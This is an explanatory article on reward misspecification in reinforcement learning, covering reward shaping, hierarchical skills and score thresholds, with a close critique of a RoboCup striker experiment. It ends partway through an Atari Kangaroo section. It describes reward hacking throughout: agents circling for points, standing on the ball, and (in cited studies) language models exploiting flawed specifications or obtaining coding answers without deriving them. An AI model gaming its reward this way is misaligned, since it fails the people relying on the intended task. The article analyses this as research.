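# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning, and whether hierarchical skills or performance thresholds can make up for it

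## Flawed rewards, skills, and what it would mean to compensate

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. Designers write the reward as a proxy for something they want. A mismatch between the two is usually called reward misspecification, and the usual example is a boat race.

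OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of everyone else. The game rewards players for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that an agent pursuing this reward would also progress. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it turned in a large circle there, timing each pass to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it outscored human players by 20 percent on average without finishing the race.

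The obvious fix is a better training signal. OpenAI considered human demonstrations, human ratings of the agent's play, and a reward function inferred from many similar games, though it conceded that an inferred reward could also be faulty. Designers could instead keep the score and change the agent. They might give it a repertoire of longer manoeuvres to choose from, which is called hierarchical reinforcement learning, or ask it only to reach a certain score. Relevant experiments range from a simulated soccer striker in 2016 to agents for NetHack and Atari games in 2026.

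The underlying problem persists. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that every frontier language model they tested exploited flawed task specifications in most of eight settings, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent in four pairs of open models. In November, Gui (2026) reported in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every coding model in the study tried to obtain the answer without deriving it, mostly on the hardest tasks.

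### What the agent maximises

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each available action. In the notation of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

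r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and γ a discount rate between 0 and 1. This sum is the return. With γ at 1 it is simply the total reward over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. With γ below 1, later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats.

The proxy reward is the reward the designers wrote down. The intended objective is what they want the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has a formula for it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot whose designer wants everything put where it belongs, but whose reward measures visible clutter. The robot could earn a high reward by hiding things under tables. That would be an exploit, which is behaviour that earns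 a high proxy return but fails the intended objective.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification broadly, as any failure of the proxy to preserve the order of preference that the true objective would give. The CoastRunners reward is misspecified because it scores circling above finishing. But so is a reward that ranks two hopeless policies in the wrong order and still puts the best policy first, which might do no harm. Where the error falls in the ranking therefore matters a good deal to whether an agent can make up for its reward.

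### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Many reward errors come from attempts to help the agent learn. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained agent that acts more or less at random may never reach it, and so learns nothing. Designers therefore add small rewards for steps that seem to lead towards the goal. These are called shaping rewards, and they have a history of producing unintended behavior. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts the story of a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. It also describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that was rewarded for heading towards a goal and learned to ride in circles.

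Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper with the same title, puts the bicycle on a line of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a move forward gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. With no discount and no time limit, the bicycle can repeat this forever and collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. The original designers made the same mistake when they rewarded driving towards the goal but did not punish driving away from it, and the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

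The slides fix this by making the penalty for moving back equal to the bonus for moving forward. A move back then gives a reward of −1 − 3 = −4, and the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus and penalty.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this into a general result in the paper behind the lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, add to the ordinary reward the amount

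F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The additions don't change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks, because the potentials of intermediate states cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the additions is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The first term approaches zero in a long discounted run, and in an undiscounted task the theorem sets the potential of the final state to zero. The second term depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent can't gain from the additions by repeating a loop.

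Klassen gives the proof in terms of action values. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under potential-based shaping, this value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

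Ng, Harada and Russell proved a converse as well: any other kind of addition may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment. The word "may" is important here. A bonus of the wrong form is not bound to do damage in a given task, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse itself relies on an assumption about the transition dynamics. (The notes also trace a similar invariance result back to Porteus in 1975.)

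A reward addition that leaves the best policy unchanged is useful mostly because it speeds up learning. The ideal potential of a state would be the return that an optimal agent could collect from there, and learning would be easy with that potential. Designers don't know this return in advance, but a rough guess helps. In one of the paper's grid worlds, where moves go as planned about 80 percent of the time, the guess was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The paper reports that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

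The theorem guarantees that adding a potential preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, which limits its use as a remedy when that reward is flawed. DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which suggests there was a sound underlying reward for finishing. In OpenAI's account, however, the score came from the targets, with no separate reward for finishing. Adding a potential to that score, even one that rose steadily towards the finish line, would still have left circling more rewarding than finishing.

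### Skills, and the controller that picks them

Shaping helps an agent find a good policy by adding intermediate rewards, while hierarchy tries to reduce the number of decisions the agent has to make. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person travelling from New York to Paris, where the actions are joint movements and the cost is the distance to Paris. Making only small improvements leaves the person stuck in the easternmost corner of the room. Taking the subway to the airport may increase the distance for a while, so an agent that explores one small movement at a time is unlikely to discover it. An agent that chooses between "take the subway" and "stay in the room" has a much shorter problem to solve.

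Sutton and his co-authors gave such extended behaviours their standard definition under the name of options. An option, or skill, has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the skill can start;
- a policy π, which selects actions while the skill runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the skill ends there.

Their example is opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. A single primitive action also counts as a skill, one that can start wherever the action is available and always ends after one step. In a slightly broader definition, the policy and the termination condition can also depend on what has happened since the skill began, so a skill can stop after a fixed time if it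 hasn't succeeded.

The controller is the policy that picks which skill runs next. Each skill acts until it ends, and then the controller picks again. A flat agent has no controller and chooses primitive actions directly.

From the controller's position the task is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process, because its choices take different lengths of time. It is a semi-Markov decision process, in which every choice has an expected reward and a joint distribution over where it will end and how long it will last. Sutton and colleagues showed that any Markov decision process, together with any fixed set of skills, forms one. If a skill runs for k steps, the controller receives

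r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k

and discounts everything after that by γᵏ. These are the same step-by-step rewards that a flat agent would have received for the same movements, with the same discounts. Grouping the steps changes nothing about what any behaviour is worth, and it is the starting point for the proof that a controller inherits the optimum of its reward. As the 1999 paper puts it, "one can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions".

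So the benefit has to come from somewhere else, and the paper's own example has two candidates. In a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, the agent has four primitive moves and eight ready-made skills, each of which takes it from inside a room to one of that room's hallways. With the goal in a hallway, a planner that used only primitive moves worked out correct values one cell further from the goal on each pass. With the hallway skills, it had correct values for every cell after two passes. The skills also sped up learning by trial and error, starting with the first episode.

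With the goal moved to the middle of a room, the hallway skills alone could no longer solve the task because they only stop in hallways, so the agent needed its primitive moves back. The restriction was a hindrance here, but if the inaccessible spot had been a lagoon with three targets that the agent could exploit for reward, the same restriction would have been enough to prevent the exploit. A set of skills both speeds up the search and rules out some behaviour, so an improvement in an experiment may come from either effect.

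Skills also differ in how much prior knowledge their designers build into them. Henaff and colleagues list several arrangements from earlier work. In one, people write the skills in advance and the agent learns only the controller. In another, people choose goal states and reward each skill for getting closer to its own. In a third, the skills and the controller are learned together from the task reward alone. For most of their own experiments, Henaff and colleagues assumed a separate reward for each skill, which they acknowledge takes more prior knowledge than learning end to end. Only the third arrangement comes close to testing the effect of hierarchy by itself.

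### Local optimum and wrong optimum

Whether any of this can help depends on what is wrong with the reward. Suppose a soccer agent gets a reward of 0.1 for each step it stands by the ball and 20 for scoring a goal. Standing by the ball for a whole 100-step episode earns 10. For simplicity, assume that bringing the ball upfield takes the entire episode, so the agent can earn either the 10 or the 20, but not both.

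Standing by the ball is then a local optimum, because no small change improves on it, although a very different behaviour would earn more. Wandering off for five steps loses 0.5 and gains nothing. Trying to score is also worse for a beginner. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 20p on average, which is less than the 10 for standing when p is below one half. An agent that learns by small adjustments will therefore keep going back to the ball. Scoring still earns more than standing, 20 compared with 10, so the best policy is the one the designers want, even though the bonus for standing is not potential-based.

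If the reward for standing rises to 0.3 a step, standing yields 30 over the episode, while an agent that scores every time gets 20. This is the wrong optimum, because the policy with the highest proxy return is an exploit. Neither practice nor better exploration helps, because an agent that had learned to score would have to unlearn it to raise its return.

Suppose both agents have a controller and two reliable skills, one that stands by the ball and one that takes it upfield and shoots. With a reward of 0.1 a step, trying each skill once is enough to show that shooting earns more reward. With 0.3 a step, the same trial shows that standing earns more, so the hierarchy only finds the exploit faster. If the designer leaves out the standing skill, the second agent will score goals too, but that improvement comes from the designer's choice of skills, since the reward is unchanged.

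A performance threshold is a level of return that the agent tries to reach instead of maximising return. It separates the two cases in a similar way. With a threshold of 15, only scoring passes in the first case, so meeting the threshold requires the intended behaviour. In the second case, both standing and scoring pass, and the threshold favours neither. If the threshold is raised to 25 in the second case, only standing passes.

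The kind of flaw a task has depends on the discount rate as well as the rewards. If standing again earns 0.1 a step and the goal comes on the last step, then with a discount rate of 0.99, scoring is worth about 7.4 at the start of the episode and standing about 6.3. With a rate of 0.98, scoring is worth about 2.7 and standing about 4.3, so standing becomes optimal. A controller that discounts once per skill, while a flat agent discounts once per step, could reverse the order in the same way. Comparing the two would then reveal little about the effect of hierarchy.

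In CoastRunners, the reward itself has the wrong optimum. OpenAI reported that the circling agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, so an ordinary race cannot be the best policy for that score. Other cases are less clear-cut. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play a boat race on a small text grid, where arrow tiles reward movement in the right direction and a hidden score tracks progress around the circuit. After reinforcement learning, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth on a single arrow. They collected about 22 in visible reward and close to 0 on the hidden score, where completing laps would have earned about 50. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task collected 24 in visible reward.

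On those figures, laps earn about two points more visible reward than the loop. That makes the loop a local optimum, and Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never sampled a lap. But two points is a small lead, and the usual method of encouraging more varied actions did not help. A small bonus for randomness left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger reduced the models' output to nonsense.

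### Three questions for each experiment

When an agent with skills or a threshold does better under a flawed reward, researchers first need to establish what kind of flaw the reward has. To do this, they need to measure the returns of both the exploit and a competent run at the intended task under the same proxy reward. Many experiments report only one of these returns, or describe the agent's behavior without reporting either. Without both, readers can mistake an agent that escaped a local optimum for one that overcame a bad reward.

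When a hierarchical agent outperforms a flat one, it can be hard to tell why, because the two usually differ in several ways at once. The hierarchical agent makes fewer decisions, each lasting longer, its skills encode some of what their designers knew about the task, and some behaviours may no longer be available to it. A performance threshold, if there is one, adds another difference. The fairest comparison gives the flat agent the same knowledge in another form and measures how much of the gap remains.

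It can be hard to tell whether the reward was really left unchanged. Potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing which policy is best. Removing a skill can change the best policy available to the agent, even though the reward stays the same. And if someone who knew the game wrote a separate reward for each skill, the agent may have learned mostly from those rewards, even if the flawed score is still in the code.

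## The RoboCup striker: risk-aware skills and a score threshold

The proposal that skills can make up for a flawed reward grew out of earlier work by Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor, of the Technion in Israel, on using skills to help agents whose policies were too simple for the task. *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2016) illustrates this problem with an S-shaped space. The agent has to get from the bottom left corner to a goal in the top right, but its policy can express only one direction of travel. More training doesn't help, because no straight line leads to the goal.

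IHOMP, the algorithm in the paper's title, divides the space into regions (five for the S) and gives each region its own skill. Every skill still moves in a straight line, but the agent changes skill when it enters a new region, so it can follow the bends. The algorithm trains one skill at a time. It treats the skill's region as a small task that ends when the agent leaves, with a reward equal to the estimated value of the state the agent enters. At first, only the skill next to the goal has anything to learn from. On the next pass, the skill in the preceding region learns to bring the agent into that last region, and useful values spread backwards until they reach the start.

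This worked in several small simulations. In Puddle World, where the agent has to avoid two puddles on its way to a goal, a flat policy that could move in only one direction did badly, but four skills on a two-by-two grid came close to the best achievable reward after two passes. In a harder pinball game, twelve skills clearly beat the flat policy but fell short of the optimum. Adding regions didn't always help. In Puddle World, a three-by-three grid did better than a four-by-four one.

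Mankowitz and colleagues also proved a bound. After enough passes, the value of the combined policy falls short of the optimum by at most

mη / (1 − γ)² + ε

where m is the number of regions, η is the largest error in any skill's solution to its own small task, and ε is an error that more passes can make as small as one likes. The bound is loose. With five regions and a discount rate of 0.9, the first term is 500η. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 10, and η has to be below 0.02 before the bound rules anything out.

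The optimum in this theorem is the highest value under the reward the designers supplied. If that reward is sound and the only problem is that the agent can't express a good policy, getting closer to the optimum is desirable. But if the best policy under the reward is an exploit, the theorem still holds, and it guarantees that well-trained skills will earn nearly as much as the exploit. A richer set of policies therefore doesn't fix a wrong reward, and it may make the agent's behavior worse.

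The paper opens by defining a problem as misspecified when an optimal solution to the written problem is inadequate for the real one. This definition covers both faults, but the experiments deal only with limited policies. Later in 2016, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor turned to the reward itself in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*. They distinguished feature-based misspecification, where the agent has too limited a set of features, from reward-based misspecification, where the reward shaping is badly designed, for example because the designer misunderstood the task. Earlier work had used skills only to compensate for poor features. They claimed that skills that can be adjusted to take more or less risk could also overcome a badly designed reward, and they tested the claim on a soccer striker using an algorithm called SARiCoS.

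### Maximising the chance of reaching a score

Most reinforcement learning agents maximise expected total reward. SARiCoS maximises the probability that the total reaches a threshold β:

maximise P(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ≥ β)

where T is the last step of the episode. The objective comes from a 2011 paper on ordinary Markov decision processes by Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*. Their motivating example is a driver on the way to the airport, who cares less about the average length of the journey than about catching the plane.

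A standard learning algorithm can't use this objective directly, since it expects a reward that it can add up and average. The conversion takes three steps. To begin with, a probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't:

P(total ≥ β) = E[ 1 if total ≥ β, otherwise 0 ]

This expresses the objective as an expected value, but that value depends on the whole history of the episode. Two strikers in the same position on the field may need to act differently if one has already collected enough reward and the other hasn't.

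Xu and Mannor show this with a two-step problem. The first step gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second step, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble that gives +1 or −2 with equal probability. It succeeds if its total reward is at least 0. Always playing safe succeeds half the time, and so does always gambling. An agent that knows its running total can play safe after +1 and gamble after −1, which succeeds 75 percent of the time. This policy has an expected total of −0.25, compared with 0 for always playing safe, so the policy that maximizes the chance of success is not the one that maximizes the expected total.

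The next step is therefore to put the running total into the state. If x is the original state and w the reward collected so far, the new state is the pair z = (x, w), and whenever the agent earns r, w becomes w + r. The threshold can then go into a new reward:

r̃ = 1 if t = T and w ≥ β, and r̃ = 0 otherwise.

Over an episode, these new rewards add up to 1 if the agent reached the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Their expected sum is the probability of success, so any algorithm that maximises expected reward can maximise that probability.

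If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, tracking the running total requires up to about 2TK copies of each original state, one for each possible total. Xu and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard in general by showing that a solver for it could also solve the knapsack problem, in which one has to pick items of sufficient total value without exceeding a weight limit. SARiCoS learns an approximate policy from experience instead of looking for an exact solution.

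Researchers still add information about return to the state. *R2L* (2025) adds the return that the agent has yet to earn, instead of the return it has already collected. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops the theory of such additions, which it calls stock augmentation, for a wider range of objectives. Neither the running total nor the threshold requires a hierarchy, as Xu and Mannor's agent chooses ordinary actions.

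### Learning which skill to use and how hard to kick

Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor added the hierarchy. A skill in SARiCoS is an ordinary option with one addition, a number y, which they call the risk-awareness parameter. For a dribbling skill, y is the power with which the striker kicks the ball ahead of itself. The controller picks a skill σ and then draws a value of y for that skill, so the probability of a particular choice is

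μ(σ, y | z) = μ_α(σ | z) · μ_Ω(y | z)

where α and Ω are the two sets of numbers that the algorithm adjusts during training. In the soccer experiment, y comes from a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Its mean is a weighted sum of the striker's coordinates, its distance from the goal and its running total of reward, plus a constant. The striker can therefore learn to kick hard in midfield and softly in front of the keeper.

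SARiCoS trains both sets of numbers by policy gradient, a method that makes choices more likely when they come before high reward. For the controller, each update moves α in the direction of

average over episodes of [ (total reward of the episode) × Σ ∇ log μ_α(σ | z) ]

where the sum runs over all the choices in the episode, and each gradient points in the direction that would make that choice more probable. The update for Ω has the same form, with y in place of σ. In this basic version, an episode that misses the threshold has a total of 0 and changes nothing, while a successful episode reinforces every choice the striker made in it. The experiments used an actor-critic variant, which also learns to estimate values and so gives less noisy updates. The designers supplied the skills, and training adjusted only the choice among them and the dribble power.

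Mankowitz and colleagues proved that, if α and Ω change at suitably different speeds and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the parameters converge with probability one to a local optimum of the objective. That optimum could still be a striker that stands on the ball forever. The proof doesn't use the threshold, so an agent that maximises expected reward has the same guarantee. The appendix also assumes that the controller's learning dynamics have a single stable resting point, which is a strong assumption for a task that is supposed to contain traps.

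### The striker and its rewards

RoboCup is an international robot soccer competition, and one of its leagues is played in a two-dimensional simulation. The experiment used Half Field Offense, a cut-down version of that simulation in which attackers try to score against defenders. One striker faced one goalkeeper and had 150 time steps to score. It had three skills: move to the ball, move to the ball and dribble towards the goal, and move to the ball and shoot. The striker trained for 20,000 episodes in each of three independent trials.

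Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor based the rewards on what they called logical soccer strategies:

- Dribbling outside the penalty box earned a small positive reward, and dribbling inside it a negative one.
- Shooting from inside or near the box earned a small positive reward, and shooting from far out a negative one.
- Moving towards the ball earned a small positive reward.
- A game-score reward on every step was positive while the striker's team was winning and negative while it was losing or drawing.

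The paper gives the sign of each reward but not its size. It lists no separate reward for scoring a goal, and a striker who equalises at 1–1 would still receive the negative reward for drawing. However, the discussion of the results mentions "a goal-scoring reward", so goals were presumably rewarded separately.

The comparison agent, which the paper calls the expected-return agent, received these rewards step by step and tried to maximise their sum. SARiCoS added them up and received a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the total had reached β = 1.0. The threshold was fixed in advance and the same whether the striker's team was winning or losing.

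In the losing scenario, the striker's team was behind 0–1 with all 150 steps left. SARiCoS learned to dribble fast, with an average power of about 100 out of a maximum of 150. It kicked hardest near the halfway line, kicked more gently as it approached the keeper, and then shot. The expected-return agent dribbled for a while, then settled on the move-to-the-ball skill and stood on the ball. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 100 evaluation episodes.

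| | SARiCoS, losing | Expected return, losing | SARiCoS, winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 74.3 ± 6.5 | 1.7 ± 1.2 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Episodes that ran out of time | 1.0 ± 1.7 | 47.0 ± 3.6 | 90.3 ± 1.5 |
| Average reward | 6.3 ± 0.2 | −0.3 ± 0.1 | 3.9 ± 1.1 |
| Episode length in steps | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 107.3 ± 3.8 | 142.3 ± 1.5 |

The average reward must be the engineered total, since the pass/fail signal can't exceed 1. SARiCoS did far better on that measure than the agent trained to maximise it.

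Standing on the ball only partly explains the expected-return agent's failure. The agent scored in about 2 episodes out of 100 and ran out of time in 47. In the remaining half or so, the keeper presumably took the ball or it went out of play, so the agent seems to have lost the ball about as often as it stood on it. These episodes lasted about 70 steps on average, if the timed-out ones ran the full 150.

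### Wasting time at 1–0

In the winning scenario, the striker's team started 1–0 up. The striker dribbled slowly upfield, collecting the small rewards for dribbling outside the box, and stood on the ball once its total reward passed the threshold. It scored in about 1 in 100 episodes and lost the ball to the keeper in about 7. Mankowitz and colleagues describe this as time-wasting, a complex human behaviour that emerges from a simple risk-sensitive objective.

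Doing very little is a reasonable way to protect a lead, and in that sense the designers got what they wanted. But the expected-return agent did almost the same thing at 0–1, where it counted as the failure. The threshold only made the striker do whatever brought the total to 1.0, which meant attacking when the game-score reward was negative and doing very little when it was positive.

The striker might have wasted time even without the threshold. When the team is ahead, the striker earns a positive reward on every step, and in Half Field Offense a goal ends the episode. An agent that maximised expected return would therefore have an incentive to keep the ball and let the clock run, unless the reward for a goal made up for the reward lost by ending early. The paper didn't test such an agent in the winning scenario, so its results don't show whether it would also have wasted time.

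Once the SARiCoS striker's total reward has passed the threshold of 1.0, further reward doesn't improve its objective. Any behaviour that keeps the total from dropping back below 1.0 then does equally well, whether the striker stands still, holds the ball or shoots.

The striker's state also didn't include the time. It consisted of positions on the field and the running total. The paper defines time-based situational awareness as acting according to the time remaining, and the best policies in Xu and Mannor's theory depend on the time step as well as on the state and the running total. Because a game-score reward arrived on every step, the total may have served as a rough substitute for a clock, but an agent with the same total early and late in the episode couldn't tell the two apart.

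### What got the striker off the ball

According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, the "learned risk aware skills" overcame the misspecified reward, but in the experiment the skills weren't enough without the threshold. The expected-return agent chose among the same three behaviours, under the same engineered rewards, and still scored fewer than 2 goals in 100 episodes.

The reward was also less misspecified than the claim suggests. Under the reward the designers had written, the agent that scored goals averaged 6.3 and the agent that didn't score averaged −0.3. The intended behaviour therefore earned more reward than the exploit, and standing on the ball was only a local optimum. Mankowitz and colleagues also describe the failing agent as stuck in a local optimum. An agent with better exploration might have found the goal-scoring policy without any change to its objective.

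Discounting might complicate this diagnosis. The published updates multiply later rewards by powers of γ, but the paper doesn't say what γ was. If γ were 0.95 per step, a reward 70 steps away would keep only about 3 percent of its value, and a goal could be worth much less to the learner than the undiscounted averages suggest. Still, the reported averages differ by more than 6 points, so a local optimum seems the more likely explanation.

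The simplified soccer agent from earlier earns 10 over an episode for standing by the ball and 20 for scoring. Suppose a beginner's attempt to score succeeds 2 percent of the time. The attempt then earns 0.4 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward will go back to standing. With a threshold of 15, the attempt is the better choice even for a beginner, because it passes in 2 percent of episodes and standing never passes.

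A pass/fail signal only works if an untrained agent sometimes succeeds, and here the skills probably mattered a great deal. *Half Field Offense* (Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues, 2016), a paper by the simulator's developers, measured how often a random agent scores. An agent that picked at random from ready-made behaviours such as moving, dribbling and shooting scored against a lone keeper in 1.8 percent of episodes. At that rate, 20,000 training episodes would contain about 360 goals. An agent that picked random low-level actions such as dashes, turns and kicks wandered around its starting point and never scored or even approached the ball, so a pass/fail signal would have given it nothing to learn from.

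Most likely, the ready-made skills produced an occasional goal, and the threshold kept the small rewards from outweighing it. But if so, much of the soccer knowledge was in the skills. Someone had already written the behaviour that gets to the ball and shoots, and the striker mostly had to learn when to use it.

### Whether the reward stayed as it was

In SARiCoS, the simulation still produced the engineered rewards and the algorithm still summed them, but the learner was no longer trained on them directly. It was trained on r̃, which was 0 on every step but the last. The engineered rewards affected training only through their running total, which the algorithm compared with β at the end.

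In the losing scenario, the score threshold came close to replacing the engineered reward with a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else. Dribbling upfield and standing on the ball didn't earn enough reward to reach 1.0, because the game-score penalty kept accumulating, so the agent had to try to score. Rewarding only goals describes what the designers wanted much better than bonuses for dribbling and approaching the ball, so we should expect an agent with suitable skills to do better with it.

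Results from the same simulator suggest that a cleaner reward would have been enough. Hausknecht and colleagues trained a striker with ready-made behaviours on a reward of +1 for a goal and −1 if the episode ended in any other way. They used SARSA, a standard algorithm that maximises expected reward, with no threshold and no running total in the state. Against one keeper, their striker scored in 88.9 percent of 1,000 evaluation episodes, compared with 73.8 percent for a policy derived from the 2012 RoboCup champions. The SARiCoS experiment used different time limits and state features, so its 74.3 percent can't be ranked against the 88.9 percent, but SARSA didn't need a threshold to score.

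Mankowitz and Mannor had already obtained a similar result with Mann in *Adaptive Skills, Adaptive Partitions (ASAP)* (2016), which trained a striker against a keeper using the same three behaviours and the ordinary expected-return objective. The algorithm learned how to divide up the field and which behaviour to favour in each part. The rewards for dribbling and shooting followed the same pattern as in the later experiment, but there was also a large reward for scoring and large penalties for losing the ball or kicking it out of play. Without a threshold, this striker performed almost as well as a good scoring controller. The larger reward for goals is the obvious explanation, though it may not be the only one, because the two experiments also differ in other ways.

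A designer could also have repaired the shaping. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, trained flat agents in the same simulator with the reward

[reduction in distance to the ball] + [1 for first reaching the ball] + 3 × [reduction in distance from ball to goal] + 5 × [1 for a goal]

The distance terms are almost potential-based shaping, and a striker that stands on the ball receives no further reward for being there. In the SARiCoS experiment, however, the striker could stand on the ball and keep collecting the reward for moving by repeatedly choosing the skill that moves to the ball.

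All seven agents that Hausknecht and Stone trained with their most reliable method learned to score, using only dashes, turns, tackles and kicks. They first learned to get the rewards for approaching the ball, at around episode 1,500, then learned to kick it towards the goal, and began to score at around episode 10,000. The goal was empty, which made the task much easier than scoring against a keeper, but the results still show that an agent without hierarchical skills can learn to do more than stay near the ball when the shaping doesn't reward it for staying there.

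### A narrower claim in 2017

The following year, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2017) published a rewritten version, *Situationally Aware Options*, with the same RoboCup figures. They wrote about vigour instead of risk, and replaced the claim about reward-based misspecification with the claim that the striker showed the *potential* to leave bad local optima caused by poor reward shaping. This describes the result better, since scoring had always been the more rewarding policy. They attributed the other agent's failure to policy gradient methods, which tend to settle into local optima quickly. In *Learning Robust Options*, Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018) cited 2017 work by Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor only as evidence that skills help with poor features.

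In the rewrite, Mankowitz and colleagues also responded to the objection that a designer could get the same behaviour by changing the reward or adding time to the state. They argued that no general method exists for writing such a strategy into a reward, so any attempt would be subjective, and that adding time makes learning inefficient. The problem of subjectivity also applies to their own method, because someone has to choose β, and choosing it sensibly requires some idea of how much reward the good and bad behaviours earn.

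For misspecification, the 2017 version used a new experiment on poor features, the Bottomless Pit of Death. The agent has to get around a wall and a pit to reach a goal while a wind blows it eastwards. Its skills, learned beforehand with ASAP, choose among four directions with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the agent's position, and from some starting points the wind carries it into the pit. The new algorithm added an adjustable parameter to each skill that could strengthen, weaken or reverse its eastward move, and also used the pass/fail objective. Over 1,000 evaluation episodes, the new agent reached the goal 132 times on average, compared with 13 for the old skills trained on expected reward.

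The improvement is large, but one agent had both a threshold and a way to resist the wind, while the other had neither. The learned parameters were lower near the pit and higher on the way to the goal, which suggests that control over the eastward move produced much of the improvement. If so, the skills made a weak policy more expressive, as in IHOMP. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −1 per step and −10 for falling into the pit, so the agent had no obvious reason to do anything but head for the goal and avoid the pit.

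### The comparisons that are missing

The striker experiment compares an agent that had skills and a threshold with one that had only the skills, so it can show that the threshold made a difference given these skills, but not what the skills added given the threshold. Measuring that would require a flat agent with the same threshold and the same running total in its state. The results for random play suggest that such an agent would rarely, if ever, score its first goal, and Hausknecht and Stone found a reward for goals alone too sparse even without a goalkeeper.

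That wouldn't make a hierarchy necessary, though. In *Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that used low-level actions in the same simulator learned to score with goals as its only outside reward, using a curiosity method that encouraged it to explore. A flat agent with a threshold and a similar incentive would be a fairer comparison for SARiCoS than one that explores by moving randomly.

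A second comparison would train the same controller, with the same three skills, on a plain reward for scoring. If it matched the 74.3 goals of SARiCoS, the benefit would come from discarding the small rewards, and the threshold would be one way of doing so. The results with SARSA and ASAP make this outcome quite likely. A third comparison would give the expected-return agent more exploration, which may be enough to escape this kind of trap. It is also unclear from the paper whether the expected-return agent could adjust its dribble power. If it couldn't, that would be another difference between the two agents.

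Three training trials are few, but the difference in goals is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing only one threshold is a more serious limitation. At 0–1, the exploit fell short of β = 1.0 because of the game-score penalty. At 1–0, with the sign of that reward reversed, the striker could reach the same threshold without scoring. A β of −1 might have let it stand on the ball in the losing scenario too. With a β higher than any episode could reach, it would never have received a reward. Results for a range of values would have shown how wide the range of thresholds that avoid both failures was, and how well a designer would need to know the rewards to choose one of them.

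## Kangaroo and Donkey Kong: skills selected by written rules

The RoboCup striker had to learn which skill to use, and nobody compared this with having the designers specify the choice. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt made that comparison in Atari games in 2026. The most useful game is Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey from the top floor while monkeys and coconuts get in her way. Punching monkeys and picking fruit both earn points.

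Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) report in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* that standard agents stay in a corner and punch monkeys until time runs out. They trained agents with three common algorithms, and no agent reached even the second floor in any test run. One algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Agents trained with PPO averaged 14,592 points.

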